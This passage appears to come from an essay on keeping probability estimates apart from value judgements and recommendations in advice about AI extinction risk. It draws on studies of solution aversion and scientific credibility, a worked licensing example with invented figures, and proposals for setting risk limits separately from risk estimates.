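The proposal also requires someone to decide which public's values count. Schroeder leaves this open for international questions, which matters here because extinction would affect every country. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder allows scientists to set aside public values that seem morally unacceptable to them, but only in a limited set of cases. For AI forecasts, the simplest course is to keep the public's values out of the probability and use them only to judge the outcomes.

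### When a promise of neutrality backfires

Hicks thinks the value-free ideal is self-defeating in politics. On almost any question, a competent scientist can make a reasonable case for another method, more data or an overlooked explanation. A company with enough money can therefore find a qualified expert to defend the conclusion it prefers and accuse the other experts of following an agenda. If officials have promised to act on neutral science alone, such a dispute gives them a reason to do nothing. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science and technology studies, calls this situation "an excess of objectivity".

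The immigration experiment, in which 73 teams reached conflicting conclusions from the same data, shows how easily someone could choose an analysis to get the result they want. But Hicks's objection applies mainly to the promise that science will settle the policy, which an adviser who labels the value premises does not make. Opponents can still attack the statistics when they really object to the cost of regulation, but others can then ask them whether they accept the stated premise about cost. Hicks would rather give the public more control over expert agencies than find a new way to defend the experts' authority.

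In *Sisyphean science*, Menon and Stegenga (2023) defend the ideal of science free of non-epistemic values. They grant that such science may be impossible, and even undesirable, but argue that scientists should still act as if it were the goal. They look for "bifurcation points", where researchers with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. The two pathologists who disagreed about whether to count a patch of tissue as a tumour had reached such a point.

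Researchers can remove some of the points where values influence their conclusions. They can gather more evidence until it passes both sides' thresholds, hide the doses from the pathologists, or report a 40% chance of a tumour instead of a verdict. They can also make the conclusion conditional, as Carrier recommends, since people with opposite values can both accept "C1 if you hold V1, and C2 if you hold V2". Each remedy takes money or time, raises ethical problems, or makes the findings less useful. Menon and Stegenga would stop applying these remedies when the drawbacks are too great.

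They argue for aiming at no influence from values, rather than as little as is worthwhile, because scientists can't tell in advance how far that influence can be reduced. They compare the problem to finding treasure buried in a featureless desert, at the closest point you can reach to a large red rock. You can't get to the rock, and wouldn't want to because it is covered in snakes, but walking towards it is the best way to find the treasure. New methods also keep changing how far scientists can reduce the influence of values. Randomised experiments, for example, removed a source of bias that earlier researchers could hardly have described.

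The story makes the problem look easier than it is, because a chasm stops the traveller at the right spot, while nothing stops an adviser from hedging a forecast until it is useless. The adviser has to judge when more neutrality is no longer worth the lost information. The ideal doesn't help with that judgment, but it does provide a sensible default. When two forecasters disagree because of their values, they should look for a statement both can accept before they argue about whose values should prevail.

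### What happens when a claim arrives with a recommendation

A practical reason to keep claims and recommendations apart is that people may reject a claim because they dislike the policy that comes with it. Campbell and Kay tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), the three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during this century, then evaluated a policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

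The effect also appeared among people on the left. In an experiment about violent break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common these crimes were when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The 33-percentage-point gap among Republicans is large but imprecise. If each group contained 30 Republicans, for example, the true gap could plausibly be from about 10 to 56 points. Larger studies of climate messages are a reason for caution about striking early results. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues first repeated tests of three well-known strategies on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuade anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and the effects differed little by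 party.

Doubting a claim because of the policy attached to it can also be rational. Someone who hears "10%, so license" may suspect that the speaker already wanted licences and chose the number to justify them. The participants might have reasoned this way about whoever wrote the warming forecast.

Recommendations could also damage trust in the person making them. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017. Nexus Media News reports that more than 1,200 people each read one of six Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and rated his credibility. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to urging particular policies. *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017) explains that Wilson lost no credibility by calling for a strong effort against climate change. Only his post calling for more nuclear power stations hurt it. However,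 with about 200 people per post, the experiment could have missed a small loss. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the results but warned scientists not to take them as permission to say anything they liked.

How advocacy affects a scientist's credibility seems to depend on both the topic and the policy. *Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, compared scientists who gave only information about flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather with scientists who also backed a controversial or an uncontroversial solution. Backing a solution raised credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. In a 2020 experiment by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland, people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do. *Megastudy testing 20 information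 interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a much larger experiment, cites this result and says there is still little evidence about which messages build trust. Open political allegiance appears to be riskier for credibility than supporting a policy. In online experiments with 3,700 Americans, fictional academics became less credible as their political posts grew stronger, whether they leaned left or right.

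Experiments on whether disclosing values makes scientists less credible have had mixed results. In 2017 Kevin Elliott and colleagues showed people statements by an invented scientist about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Disclosing values could reduce the scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2022 and did not find a general penalty for disclosure. Participants trusted a scientist who valued public health more than one who valued economic growth, largely regardless of their own priorities. So disclosure may help or hurt depending on which values a scientist discloses, which would tempt scientists to disclose only popular ones.

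None of these experiments was about AI, and they measured what people believed, not whether they were right to believe it. They give advisers a reason to present a forecast alongside several policies, so that fewer people feel that accepting the forecast commits them to a policy they oppose. They don't justify hiding a recommendation until the audience has accepted the forecast, because anyone who later found out would have good reason to distrust both the forecast and the recommendation.

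### The licensing sentence in six parts

The example at the start of this report was "There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, so governments should license the training of advanced AI." An adviser who wanted it to be useful to people with different values could write this instead. All the figures are invented.

| Part | What the adviser writes |
|---|---|
| Endpoint and date | No humans are alive at the end of 2036, and AI is the cause. |
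| Probability under each policy | 10% with no new law, 9% with compulsory audits and 5% with licensing. Each figure is for what would happen if governments adopted that policy now, whatever their reasons. |
| State of the evidence | These are judgements, because nobody has past cases to count. Other informed forecasters give figures from below 1% to above 20%. The 5% assumes that all the leading AI countries enforce the licences. |
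| Value premises | Extinction is the worst outcome. Licensing would cost 3% of the difference in value between extinction and survival with no new law, and audits would cost 0.5%. Governments may impose either without every company's consent. |
| Recommendation | Governments should license the training of advanced AI. |
| What would change it | Evidence that licensing would leave the risk above 6.7%, or a good argument that it costs more than 4.7%. In either case, audits would be better. |

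The last row follows from the others. Audits have an expected utility of 0.91 × 99.5, or about 90.5. Licensing has an expected utility of (1 − *p*) × 97, where *p* is the remaining risk, so it is better only if *p* is below about 6.7%. If the remaining risk is 5%, licensing is better only if its cost is below about 4.7%. A reader can use these thresholds to see how wrong the adviser's estimates would have to be to change the advice.

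The table also helps people disagree more precisely. Ben can accept the first three rows, replace the 3% with his own 10% and recommend audits. An engineer who doubts that foreign governments would enforce licences can challenge the 5% without saying anything about liberty. Someone who cares about permanent disempowerment can object to the first row because the forecast ignores that outcome.

The labels don't guarantee that the adviser kept the rows apart while thinking about them. Dread could still have raised the 10% figure, and the adviser chose which three policies to include. A careful version would also split the cost of licensing into its factual and evaluative parts. But a reader can see where to look for each of these problems much more easily than in the original sentence.

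### Setting a limit apart from an estimate

Regulators of dangerous industries often have one body decide how much risk is acceptable and another estimate whether a particular plant or aircraft exceeds that level. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe a version for AI. Developers would map the ways their systems could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. Independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the limits to policymakers, because they depend on how much risk a society will tolerate.

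Setting the limit for acceptable risk before measuring the risk makes the limit harder to adjust afterwards. If a company learns that its new model carries a 2% risk and only then sets the limit, it has an obvious reason to set it at 3%.

Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given level of harm may be, with capability thresholds, which limit what an AI system may be able to do without further safeguards. Testers can more easily check whether a model can help someone build a weapon than estimate how likely someone is to build one. But a capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.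 They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI formally separates risk limits from risk estimates, but the same company produces both. The code asks the companies that sign it to model the gravest risks, as Touzet and colleagues note, and to decide in advance which risks they will accept. The companies define the acceptable levels themselves, largely in terms of what their models can do, and the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

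Even an independent limit would leave several value judgements to make. Suppose the limit is 1% and the estimate runs from 0.5% to 3%. The regulator must decide whether the middle or the top of the range has to stay below the limit, which is the problem of inductive risk again. The regulator must also decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together. If each new model is allowed a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction and companies release 100 models with independent risks, the total risk is about 1%. And because the limit is based only on the size of the risk, it could permit a pointless project just below it and forbid a very beneficial one just above it.

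The physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Some later accounts instead give one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, denied there had ever been such a probability and said the calculations had shown that a runaway reaction was impossible.

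In Buck's version, three in a million was the limit and the calculation produced a separate estimate. Tegmark's constant is only an estimate, so a company could publish it without saying at what figure it would stop. The estimate also depends on what companies and governments do, so it isn't really constant. Even if Bethe was right about the history, the story still illustrates a workable separation. A decision-maker names an unacceptable level of risk, someone else estimates the actual level, and others can dispute both numbers.

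### Should someone who sees grave danger also recommend action?

Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing today. If she only gives the council the figure, she has kept her facts and values apart, but most people would think she had failed them. She should also tell the council to close the bridge. Leaving out the recommendation can even mislead, because people may reasonably assume that an expert who proposes nothing isn't very worried.

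Experts also have useful knowledge about remedies. AI researchers may know which tests a company could cheat on, or which safeguards it could add within a month. A politician who hears only the probability may choose a measure that the researchers know would be useless. Roussos counts raising the alarm and formulating possible policies among the roles scientists already play. Carrier agrees that scientists who foresee a danger may have a responsibility to warn the public, and praises those who campaign openly. He only asks them not to present their campaigning as scientific advice.

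But the bridge is an easy case, because almost everyone wants to avoid a collapse and closing the bridge would certainly keep people off it. With licensing, there is less agreement about the goal and less certainty that the policy would work. A researcher who knows a lot about how AI systems fail may know very little about how governments enforce laws. That researcher has strong grounds for saying "this is dangerous, and somebody should reduce the risk", but weaker grounds for "license it".

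A researcher who labels which statements are empirical and which are recommendations can make both, without pretending to be indifferent to whether everyone dies. They can write the rows on probability and evidence as an expert, then argue for licensing as a citizen who has thought hard about the problem. Readers who trust the forecast but not the politics can still use the expert part.

Sometimes there is no time to write out all six rows. Someone who smells gas should shout "get out" and explain later. But a licensing law takes months to pass, so its supporters have time to write them all out.
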